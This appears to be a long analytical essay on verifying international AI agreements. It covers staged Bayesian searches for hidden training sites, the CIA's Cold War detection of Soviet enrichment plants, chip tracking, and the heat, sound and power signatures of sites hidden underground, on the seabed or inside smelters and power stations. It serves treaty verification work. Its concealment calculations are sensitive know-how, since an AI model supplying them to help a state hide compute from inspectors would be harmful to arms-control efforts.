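Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could hold a training facility, and ten of them do. The base rate, which is the share of candidates that really are what the searcher is looking for, is then one in 10,000. A program examines satellite images of every candidate. It recognises 95% of the AI sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

*AI sites flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5*

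*other buildings flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000*

The program classifies 99% of the buildings correctly, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Both error rates are assumptions, and a real program's could easily be higher.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that extends to further signs:

*odds after a sign = odds before × (share of AI sites with the sign ÷ share of other buildings with it)*

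The odds that a random candidate is an AI site start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 95 times as common among AI sites as among other buildings, so it raises the odds to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

A second sign could be a flat electricity load. If 90% of AI sites and 2% of other buildings have one, and the two signs are independent, the odds that a listed building is an AI site improve another 45 times, to about 3 to 7. The list shrinks from about 1,010 buildings to 29, about nine of which are AI sites. That is few enough to check by hand, even though each sign is nearly useless alone.

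### Signs that share a cause

The 2% figure describes all the other buildings in the country, but the second test matters only for the 1,000 the program has already flagged. Many of those have large cooling plants because they use a lot of electricity around the clock. If 40% of them have flat loads, the second test multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and 400 false alarms remain.

Power use and heat output are the clearest example of signatures with a shared cause, because the electricity a facility uses turns into heat. An observer who has measured one learns little more about the type of facility by measuring the other. A bitcoin mine, like an AI training facility, uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, and it also has noisy fans and a roof that stays warm on winter nights.

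Koopmanschap and Barten call the visual and power channels independent, arguing that a facility built to look like a normal building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. This is a good argument about concealment, because disguising the roof doesn't hide the power use. It doesn't hold for false alarms, which come largely from the same buildings in both channels. Misses are also partly linked, because a small facility is harder to recognise in both images and electricity records.

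The table compares ways of using the two signs. The "either" rule flags a building that shows at least one of them.

| Rule | AI sites flagged, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Image sign only | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Both signs, if independent | 8.6 | 20 |
| Both signs, if the look-alikes overlap | 8.6 | 400 |
| Either sign, if independent | 9.95 | 2,980 |

More useful second signs are those that a cold store or bitcoin mine would not normally show, such as large purchases of AI chips or recruitment of AI engineers. The regular power swing of synchronous training would also help, because bitcoin machines work independently of one another. These signs are harder to obtain than a satellite image, so it makes sense to look for them only at sites that easier tests have already picked out.

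### From cheap images to inspections

In a staged search, each step costs more per building than the one before and examines fewer buildings. Suppose analysts buy sharp images of the roughly 1,010 flagged buildings, rule out 90% of the false alarms and wrongly discard 5% of the AI sites. That leaves nine AI sites and 100 other buildings. If analysts then use electricity and company records to eliminate 80% of the other buildings, but wrongly discard another 10% of the AI sites, inspectors have 28 places to visit and will find AI chips at eight of them. Visiting 1,000 buildings at random would find an average of 0.1 AI sites.

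Images are relatively cheap. Sharp pictures of 1,000 sites of one square kilometre each would cost between $15,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars at prices cited by the Federation of American Scientists, although minimum orders would raise the total. Inspections are scarcer than images. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 a year.

Later stages never examine a site that the first stage misses, so the first test should flag any plausible site, even if it produces several thousand false alarms. Rechecking an image takes little effort, and a missed site may cause the treaty to fail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar sequence in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, under which remote sensor stations would detect an event and inspectors would then investigate on site.

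What a search proves when it finds nothing depends on how suspicious the searcher was to begin with. The staged search above finds about 81% of hidden sites. If a government thought there was a 10% chance that its rival had one, a clean result lowers that to about 2%:

*0.10 × 0.19 ÷ (0.10 × 0.19 + 0.90) = 0.02*

If the probability started at 50%, it would still be 16%. Repeating the search next year would help less than the formula suggests, because a design that hid a site the first time would probably hide it again.

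Nuclear inspectors accept some risk of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites this target and infers that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would go unnoticed. That estimate is optimistic, because measuring material at a known plant is much easier than finding an unknown one.

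### How the search differs between observers

An outside observer can complete the first two stages and part of the third. This produces a ranked list of suspicious buildings, but the observer can't go inside to check them. A government can still use the list to ask the host for explanations or to direct its intelligence agencies to the top entries.

An inspector can go further but depends on the host's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating in steps when findings are ambiguous: asking for clarification, investigating a particular site, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding that a computing cluster pause, and imposing partial penalties. It adds that a treaty could treat refusing an inspection as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does. But refusal is fairly weak evidence, because a state with a secret radar laboratory would also turn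 inspectors away, so the rule works mainly by deterring refusal.

A domestic controller can start with electricity meters instead of images. It can sort every customer in the country by size and steadiness of load, then send inspectors to all the large, steady ones. A thousand teams, each visiting four buildings a day, could check all 100,000 candidates in 25 working days. False alarms hardly matter then, because checking one takes a couple of hours and needs nobody's consent.

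The controller can also cut the power to a district. A hidden site there must then stop work or switch to batteries and generators. If it stops, the training run loses everything since its last saved copy. If it switches, its engines and cooling fans become some of the few hot, loud machines still running in the area, and a drone with a thermal camera could find them in a night. Hospitals and telephone exchanges also have generators, but the controller knows where those are. A site that never used the grid would keep running and be conspicuous for the same reason. Each power cut would disrupt thousands of homes and businesses, so only a controller that cared little about the disruption would use this method widely.

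The weak point of such a search is the people who carry it out. Meter readers can take bribes, and local officials can protect a project. Much of China's bitcoin mining may have survived the 2021 ban this way.

### Oak Ridge and the Urals

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest historical precedent for secret facilities that use huge amounts of electricity. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. For decades the main method was gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which enriches it very slightly. The compressors run day and night and turn their electricity into heat, much as AI chips do.

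The United States built its first enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The diffusion building, K-25, went up between June 1943 and early 1945 and was larger than the Pentagon, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. The plant employed 12,000 people, and the town, designed for 13,000, had 50,000 residents by the summer of 1944.

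Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from the records that Oak Ridge averaged 269 MW in August 1945, its peak month, or about 0.9% of national generation. Most of that went to a separate plant, which enriched uranium with magnets. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge, wrote that the site consumed one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, since Oak Ridge's full 310 MW connection came to about an eighth of the utility's capacity. The site would have been easy to overlook in national statistics but impossible to overlook at the utility.

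The Soviet Union began building its own enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk) in the Urals in 1946 or 1947. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviets placed such nuclear cities deep in forests and left them off maps. By the late 1950s the CIA knew or suspected where the main Urals plants were, but not how much they produced. A plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to work out how much power the plants received.

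In *The Decryption of a Picture*, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power grid, did the work. In August 1958 Reeves found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters and cropped the edges.

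Reeves started with one board that was long enough for many generators. He used a trade journal to match the arrangement of its power lines to a hydroelectric station near Perm, which had 24 generators. British engineers who had visited two other stations in 1957 had counted five and eight generators, and he found boards that matched those counts. He filled in the rest from 103 articles in Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 photographs taken on the ground, and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted across the country.

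The Soviet press had reported two high-voltage lines from a northern power station to Sverdlovsk, but the diagram showed only one arriving. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station, and it reached only as far as Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959 he estimated that the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and detailed study of the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. That is impressive accuracy for an estimate based on a censored photograph, but he made it about 12 years after construction began, and the CIA already knew where the plant was. Nobody has shown that the same method could have found the plant without that knowledge.

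### A tailor and a fur hat

The plant near Tomsk, in Siberia, is a better test of whether a secret plant could be found. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* explains that the U-2's best images covered a strip only five miles wide and that Tomsk was at the limit of the plane's range, so the CIA needed a location before the flight because the pilot could not search for the site. The Soviets had barred foreigners from the city since 1952, and the evidence consisted mainly of three interviews and a hat.

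A blacksmith who had worked in Tomsk reported a local joke that the town should be called "Atomsk". Another returnee had heard of a factory that made "fillings for atomic weapons", but his interrogator noted that he had a very poor memory and seemed mentally unwell. Even together, these two reports were worth little, since both men could have picked up the same rumour. A third witness, a German prisoner who had worked as a tailor, saw some 12,000 convict labourers arrive within eight days in the spring of 1949 and go to work in a fenced area north of the city. Officers from the construction staff came to have their uniforms fitted, and his supervisor told him that the plant would be for atomic energy.

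The hat came from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk. Its surface carried 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in uranium-235. The laboratory found no uranium-236, which ruled out fallout from bomb tests and material that had been through a reactor. This evidence was independent of the rumours, and it established that the plant enriched uranium. On 21 August 1957 the U-2 flew over the location the tailor had described and photographed a complex of about 40 square miles.

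The search had taken eight years from the workers' arrival. The diffusion plant was about a sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, which by then drew around 2,000 MW, so it probably used about 330 MW. A load of that size, with a 400 MW power station beside it, had not revealed the plant's location.

Aerial photography can also find sites without a lead. One of the same flights happened to pass over an unknown town of 20,000 people on Lake Balkhash, which turned out to be the headquarters of a missile defence test range.

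### Centrifuges and the limits of the precedent

Gas centrifuges later made enrichment much harder to detect. They use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same work, so a centrifuge plant with the output of Verkh-Neyvinsk would draw about 20 MW. Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow had far smaller outputs, and power consumption played no known part in exposing them. An Iranian opposition group made Natanz public, and Western intelligence agencies knew of Fordow, which is inside a mountain, before Iran declared it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

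AI chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, though more gradually than enrichment did. At the 1.6-fold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, a fifty-fold saving would take a little over eight years. So far the largest developers have used the gains to compute more and have kept increasing their power use, which makes their facilities more like Oak Ridge than Natanz. A project that aimed only for a fixed level of computing would need less power as chips improved and become steadily harder to find.

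In other ways, the precedent makes finding a secret training site look easier than it would be. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated that the whole region had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity in 1961, so Verkh-Neyvinsk alone could have taken about a seventh of it. The United States now uses roughly 500 GW on average, and a 1 GW training site would be 0.2% of that. A 1,000 MW load in a Soviet forest also had few innocent explanations, whereas hundreds of ordinary data centres now draw more than 10 MW each.

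AI training also leaves no residue like the one on the fur hat. Enriched uranium clings to clothes and doesn't occur in nature, so a trace of it is close to proof of enrichment. A laboratory that tested the coat of a technician from a training site would find no sign of the computing done there.

The most serious difference is time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warnings before a cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. A warning that took eight or twelve years would come far too late, because a training run takes weeks or months. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic" for a related reason. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but a lead in AI might bring a lasting monopoly, and a state that believes this has more reason to cheat.

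Commercial satellites can now photograph in an afternoon what the CIA once needed a piloted flight and the president's approval to photograph. The free Sentinel-2 archive would probably have shown the clearing of 40 square miles of Siberian forest within weeks. The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to how long a very large new site could stay hidden today. It is more useful for cases where images don't help, in which most of the useful evidence came from people who had seen or heard something.

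### What capable AI changes

The U-2 also photographed uranium mines at Bystrovka in August 1957, but Lowenhaupt reports that nobody found them in the film for another year. Automated analysis is most useful for failures like this, where the evidence exists but nobody has had time to look at it. At ten minutes per alarm, one analyst could review the 1,010 alarms in the worked example in about a month. A search of ten million buildings with the same error rates would produce 100,000 false alarms, which would take one analyst eight years to review. Software that reads images and documents as well as a trained analyst could review them in days.

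Reeves spent five months cross-checking newspapers, prisoner reports and line lengths. Current AI models do this kind of work well, as Epoch AI's permit searches show. But automation can't supply information that the sources don't contain. If a building has no visible cooling equipment and its utility records are secret, a better analyst will be just as unsure about it.

Hiders can use AI too. *AI and ISR*, an article on AI in military surveillance, mentions studies in which a printed pattern on a car's roof made the car invisible to detection software. A human analyst would still see the car, so such tricks work best against a fully automated search. Critics cited in the article also say that hiders have historically adapted faster than searchers expected.

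*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models the chance of detecting a secret nuclear weapons programme. That chance depends on the gap between technology that helps proliferators and technology that helps detectors, and it is 50% when the gap is zero. In the model, AI steadily speeds up the first kind of technology, while the second improves in steps. The paper's summary concludes that detection "may no longer suffice" unless governments also control the enabling technology. This conclusion follows largely from the assumed growth rates, and the 50% is also assumed, so the conclusion is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

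AI may help concealment more by reducing the number of people who know about a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Each is a potential whistleblower, and the lists leave out builders and maintenance staff. As AI takes over engineering work, a secret project could need far fewer people. It would still need some to build the halls and replace broken machines, and support workers can be valuable witnesses. The most useful witness to the Tomsk plant, for example, was a man who altered uniforms.

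### Searching for sites or tracking chips

If hidden sites are this hard to find, a treaty could require monitoring of the chips instead, as Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They first argue that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Some existing naval reactors could each power several such clusters.

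Their second argument is that a treaty would regulate AI chips, and data centres are only a rough stand-in for them. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Some of the buildings would belong to intelligence services that would never let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20% of data centre power. That figure is certainly too low now, so the argument is weaker for large new sites, but not for the thousands of older, smaller ones.

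The third argument is the strongest. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips' circuits. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for advanced chips would also be much larger and harder to conceal than a secret data centre.

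*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists satellite images and inspections of suspect sites among 15 "supplementary" mechanisms, which it describes as too limited or too easy to evade to be relied on. These mechanisms are separate from its six main layers of verification. The main layers address hidden clusters through checks on random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, hardware that refuses to run without permission, and whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The permission hardware doesn't yet exist in a form that a state couldn't break.

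Baker and colleagues still want satellite images, because avoiding them creates other risks for the builder. A state that hides a data centre under the sea may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there, and any of that company's employees could reveal the project. The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that a treaty should monitor both chips and data centre construction, and that monitoring data centres may be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

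Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once a treaty tracks every new chip, a search for hidden capacity is needed only at the start, to find the chips that buyers already own. Estimates of how well this search would work vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its Plan A to trace chips in giant data centres by the size of the sites, and the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The method also needs full access to the records of both sides' companies, which no outside observer has.

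Chip records and site searches are most useful together, because the records can change the base rate. Suppose the records show that 100,000 H100s have gone missing in one country. If the chips are all in one place, they need about 145 MW of IT power, and the country may have only 500 facilities that could supply that much. The image program from the worked example would then produce about five false alarms instead of 1,000, and inspectors could visit every flagged building within a week. If the chips are spread over dozens of small sites, the list of candidates grows to many thousands again.

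## Hiding one large site underground, underwater or inside industry

Even if chip records show that 100,000 H100s are missing, someone still has to find them. A builder could put them all underground or underwater, out of sight of satellites, or inside an existing industrial plant that already uses a lot of power.

Newer chips make such a site smaller because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) lists 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW of IT power, or 0.82 kW each, at a site that seems to use Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW by the end of 2026, or 0.35 kW each. At those rates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 82 MW or 35 MW, compared with 145 MW for actual H100s. The calculations for underground sites assume 100 MW, and the flows of heat, air and water scale in proportion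 to power.

### Why the heat has to leave the mountain

A mountain contains so much rock that it might seem able to absorb a data centre's heat. In a year, a 100 MW site gives off 3.15 × 10¹⁵ joules. Warming a cubic metre of rock by 1 K takes about 2.2 million joules, so if the rock can warm by 20 K, the site needs:

*3.15 × 10¹⁵ J ÷ (2.2 million J/m³ per K × 20 K) ≈ 70 million m³*

That is a cube of rock more than 400 m on each side. Many mountains are bigger, but heat moves through rock extremely slowly. How far it gets depends on the rock's thermal diffusivity, which is around one millionth of a square metre per second:

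*distance in a year ≈ 2 × √(0.000001 m²/s × 31.5 million s) ≈ 11 m*

The 100 MW hall from the shielding example measures 150 by 100 by 10 m and has a surface area of 35,000 square metres. The nearest 10 m of rock has a volume of roughly 350,000 cubic metres, about 0.5% of the volume needed to store the site's heat for a year. Over a whole year, this rock would store less than two days' worth of heat.

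The rest has to leave as warm air or warm water:

*air warmed by 15 K: 100,000,000 W ÷ (1,210 J/m³ per K × 15 K) ≈ 5,500 m³/s*

*water warmed by 10 K: 100,000,000 W ÷ (4.19 million J/m³ per K × 10 K) ≈ 2.4 m³/s*

At 10 metres per second, the air needs 550 square metres of outlets, about the combined cross-section of seven road tunnels, and the same area of intakes. The warm outlets would fill about 45 pixels in a HotSat image. The water would fit through a single pipe 1.2 m wide.

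A 100 MW underground site therefore almost has to be near a river, a large lake or the sea. Cooling towers on the surface would also work, but an analyst could count their fans as easily as at any other data centre. A 10 MW site could be built in more places. It needs about 550 cubic metres of air per second for cooling, and large working mines already move several hundred cubic metres per second through their tunnels.

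### Spoil, entrances and power lines

Burying a site removes the signatures that analysts rely on most. The data hall, its roof and its generators are hidden from view, and rock blocks the radio noise and most of the sound. The site still draws electricity and gives off heat, and digging creates new traces.

Building the hall described above means removing 150,000 cubic metres of rock, or about 400,000 tonnes. Access tunnels and equipment rooms add to this. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so a heap 5 m high would cover 45,000 square metres, or 450 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A crew blasting out 400 cubic metres a day at one rock face would take about a year, but crews can shorten this by working on several faces at once.

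A heap of rock is not suspicious beside a dam, a railway tunnel or a quarry. In June 2026, the Intacture data centre opened 100 m down inside a working quarry in the Italian Dolomites, according to ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026). Lorries full of rock are normal there. An abandoned mine is even better for the builder because it was dug decades ago.

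The entrances and traffic stay visible either way. Imagery analysts quoted by Defense One (2021) judged, partly from hardened roads and a new car park, that Iran had mostly finished building a new centrifuge assembly hall. They expected it to start work in 18 months to two years. But they already knew the site's purpose, and a hardened road to an unknown tunnel could equally lead to an ammunition store.

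Even a water-cooled site needs a power line, ventilation for its staff and a way to clear smoke, and any backup engines need exhaust shafts. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that Lefdal, a data center in a former mine on the Norwegian coast, put its new transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. This keeps the substation out of satellite images, but the site still had to connect to the regional 132 kV network, which leaves a record at the utility.

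Generating the power inside the mountain avoids a grid connection but adds heat. Gas turbines producing 100 MW of electricity would send another 186 MW of heat up the exhaust shafts. A naval reactor, the covert supply that Scher and Thiergart mention, runs for years without refuelling but turns only about a quarter to a third of its heat into electricity. For the same output, it would add 200–300 MW of waste heat, so the site would need three to four times as much cooling water.

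### Underground data centres in operation

Lefdal shows that the engineering works at a useful scale. Its new majority owner, 3i Infrastructure, says it has 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction on one of the mine's six levels. Twelve 7.5 MW heat exchangers can transfer 90 MW of heat to fjord water (BeBeez). The whole mine has up to 120,000 square metres in 75 halls, most of them empty, according to Baxtel, and could eventually reach 200 MW.

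If Lefdal filled 80 MW with AI chips as efficient as those expected at Narvik, it would hold roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth as many as Colossus 2 but well above the limits in some proposed treaties. Lefdal advertises for customers, so it is evidence about cooling and construction but not about secrecy.

Sources disagree about the cost of going underground mainly because some discuss new excavations and others discuss reused mines. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, considers new underground sites too expensive for most companies because they need drilling, waterproofing, air handling and a shell strong enough to carry the soil. Each expansion also requires more blasting. Lefdal's Mats Andersson told Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* that reusing a mine costs only 40–50% as much as building above ground. Andersson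 has a commercial interest in this claim, but a mine's halls are already dug. Fadilpasic agrees that old mines can be cheap but adds that few have enough power nearby.

Neither figure matters much for an AI site, because the chips cost far more than the building. At an assumed $300 per cubic metre, digging out the example hall would cost $45 million, about 1% of the site's estimated $3.8 billion total cost. The year of digging is probably a bigger drawback than the expense. Reliability suffers little, since technicians can walk to the servers as in any other data centre.

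Much larger underground sites exist only as plans. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, describes a company's proposal for up to 1,000 MW of IT load on 30 acres (12 hectares), without grid power or municipal water. Such a site would have to shed more than 8 kilowatts of heat per square metre of land, about eight times the intensity of midday sunlight, and the equipment needed to do so would be very hard to miss.

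The United Arab Emirates is considering building data centres underground to protect them, after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there in March. Officials may bury parts of a planned 5 GW AI project and put the most sensitive military data inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. If other states do the same, an underground data centre will no longer be suspicious in itself.

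Iran's armed forces also published a video in April with a map that supposedly showed the project's first site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location, which had not been public. A gigawatt site that hundreds of contractors know about is hard to hide, and little effort went into hiding this one, but the case shows that withholding an address does little to protect a project. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as "costly to conceal" and warns that even hardened ones remain exposed to attacks on their power supply.

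### Pods on the seabed

An underwater data centre is a group of steel pods on the seabed, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Some pods contain dry nitrogen and are cooled by piped seawater. In others, the servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity and passes the heat out through the pod walls.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, is the most detailed assessment of underwater data centers as a way to break an AI treaty. It examines whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, and whether anyone would notice.

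No existing underwater project comes close to that size. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kW off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. A newer site off Shanghai began operating in May 2026. Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026) gives its capacity as 24 MW, but according to Teague and colleagues, that is the planned total and only 2.3 MW was running in May. The structure is only partly submerged.

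Teague and colleagues estimate that the chips in their example would draw 70 MW and the whole cluster about 150 MW, or 200 MW as a high estimate for denser hardware. The high estimate makes sense if the number of chips is fixed, because newer chips each draw more power. For a fixed amount of computing, newer chips need less power in total, and at Narvik's projected rate the cluster would need about 35 MW. The example is therefore pessimistic for the builder, and a real project a year from now could need several times less power.

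Power and cooling are the easy part of putting the cluster underwater. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and Natick's cooling used only 3% of its power in an early test. At 2 MW per pod, which is more than any independently confirmed pod has used, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods. Spaced 15–30 m apart, they would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

An underwater facility has almost nothing that a satellite could recognise. It has no fans, generators or warm roofs, and seawater blocks radio waves, visible light and radar. However, its power cable has to come ashore, and the landing site needs a grid connection or its own power station.

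### Warm water and a steady hum

The heat goes into the surrounding water, and some of it reaches the surface. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3–0.5 °C even in fairly steady regions, so a smaller rise would be lost in the variation. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the current must be to keep the rise below 0.3 °C in an unfavourable case, where the pods stand close together and the heat stays in the top 10 m of water:

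*slowest safe current = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise × width × depth)*

*200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J/m³ per K × 0.3 K × 100 m × 10 m) = 0.17 m/s*

Most open coastal waters move faster than this. At 35 MW, a current of 0.03 metres per second would be enough.

Still water carries heat away slowly. In a lake where wind moves the water at only 0.005 metres per second, a 150 MW cluster 300 m wide would warm the water by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed through a depth of 35 m. In summer, when a warm upper layer keeps the heat in the top 10 m, the rise would be about 2.4 °C. Sheltered bays and lakes are therefore the worst places to hide the heat, even though secret construction would be easiest there.

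Researchers have used satellite images to track the warm plume from a 5,900 MW Korean nuclear power station up to 100 km from its outlet. But that station releases far more heat, and releases it at the surface. Teague and colleagues also doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct for water vapour and measure the sea's true temperature. However, an analyst needs only the contrast between neighbouring pixels to find a plume, so the missing channels are a smaller obstacle than the natural variation in the sea's temperature.

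Sound carries farther than heat. Transformers in the pods would produce a steady tone at 100 or 120 Hz. Teague and colleagues estimate the level of the whole cluster at 127–147 dB on the scale used underwater, which is not comparable with decibels in air. A single offshore wind turbine reaches about 156 dB. In shallow water, a simple model gives the distance at which the tone fades to the 75 dB that a good receiver could still detect:

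*range in metres = 10^((source level − 75) ÷ 15)*

This gives a detection range of 3 to 60 km. Shallow seabeds absorb more sound than the model assumes, so Teague and colleagues settle on 5 to 20 km. A state's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so a listener would usually have to place a sensor inside it, secretly or with permission. The US Navy's long-range listening network would help little because it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over hundreds of kilometres, and pods at 35 m lie far above that layer.

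A detected tone would still be weak evidence, because ships, wind farms, oil platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could confirm whether pods are there by imaging them in a few passes. The host state could hear the vehicle approach, so a treaty would have to allow such surveys explicitly. A state that refused them would attract suspicion, although navies have other reasons to keep foreign sonar away from their coasts.

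### Repairs, ships and shipyards

Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the main obstacle. During 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips:

*419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 47 a day*

That is one interruption every half hour. With GB200s, about 40,000 chips would do the same computing, and the same failure rate per chip would give around 19 interruptions a day.

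Software can handle many interruptions by restarting the run on spare machines. But some common faults need a technician, such as a dirty optical fibre or a network plug that has to be unplugged and plugged back in. In a sealed pod, these faults can't be fixed until a ship lifts the pod out of the water.

By contrast, fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because its nitrogen atmosphere prevented corrosion and nobody bumped into the equipment. But Natick had no GPUs and did not run one job across all its machines. Nitrogen would also do little to protect the optical links, which are a major source of faults in AI clusters.

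A state could install spare chips and duplicate network links in an underwater data centre instead of repairing equipment that fails. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbital data centres, which pose a similar problem, might need about 38% more supporting hardware over five years because nobody can replace failed chips. A single training run lasts only months, so the extra cost underwater might be lower, and a state that badly wanted secrecy could afford it either way.

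Spacing pods far apart to spread their heat also makes them harder to network. Copper cables between racks work up to about 3 m, and common optical cables up to roughly 50 m. A hundred pods at 30 m spacing would form a square 300 m across, which would need more expensive long-range optics.

Construction offers the best chance of detection. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a crew switches its transponder off, radar satellites can still image the ship, and other satellites can locate it from its navigation radar, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

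These bottlenecks may not last. If a commercial market develops, ordinary factories could mass-produce the pods. A 35 MW cable would also look much like the many cables China lays to connect offshore wind farms. Tracking cable-laying ships would reveal the new cable, but an analyst would still have to determine what it connects to.

### Inside a factory, a power station or another data centre

Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are easier places for a secret cluster than the seabed. Technicians can replace a faulty part within hours, equipment arrives in ordinary lorries, and staff attract no attention. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but they don't need shipyards or cable ships. Teague and colleagues calculated only the underwater case, so their ranking is a judgement, but the difference in maintenance alone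 makes it convincing.

Putting a training site inside an existing industrial plant hides its electricity use, which building it underground or underwater does not. A smelter that draws 400 MW day and night already has the power line, substation and flat load of a training site. If its owner diverted 100 MW to AI chips, the meter would show almost no change.

However, the smelter would make about 62,500 tonnes less aluminium a year, a quarter of its normal output, and take in roughly 120,000 tonnes less alumina, the white powder it turns into metal. An inspector could compare the electricity bill with the sales records. An outside observer could look for fewer ore ships and smaller stockpiles, although a fall in demand for aluminium would have the same effects.

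The cooling equipment would also be unusual for a smelter. Smelting cells run at about 960 °C and lose their heat through vents in the roof. Chips need a supply of fairly cool water, so the smelter would have to add coolers with around 1,000 square metres of fan openings. Analysts could find the coolers by comparing images from two dates, but only if they thought to check the smelter.

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations already have large cooling systems. A coal-fired station that generates 500 MW might reject 650 MW of heat through its cooling towers. A 100 MW AI facility on the site would add only about 15% to that, which a satellite image would be unlikely to reveal. However, the station would burn enough coal for 500 MW and deliver only 400 MW to the grid. An inspector with fuel and grid records, or a domestic controller with its own meters, could quickly find the difference.

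Light industry offers much less cover at this scale. The appliance factory that SpaceXAI converted in Memphis needed new substations, rows of coolers and dozens of gas turbines. A factory that normally stops work at night would also suddenly draw steady power around the clock. Only heavy industry has 100 MW to spare. A country might have a few hundred such plants, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but considerably more plants could spare 35 MW.

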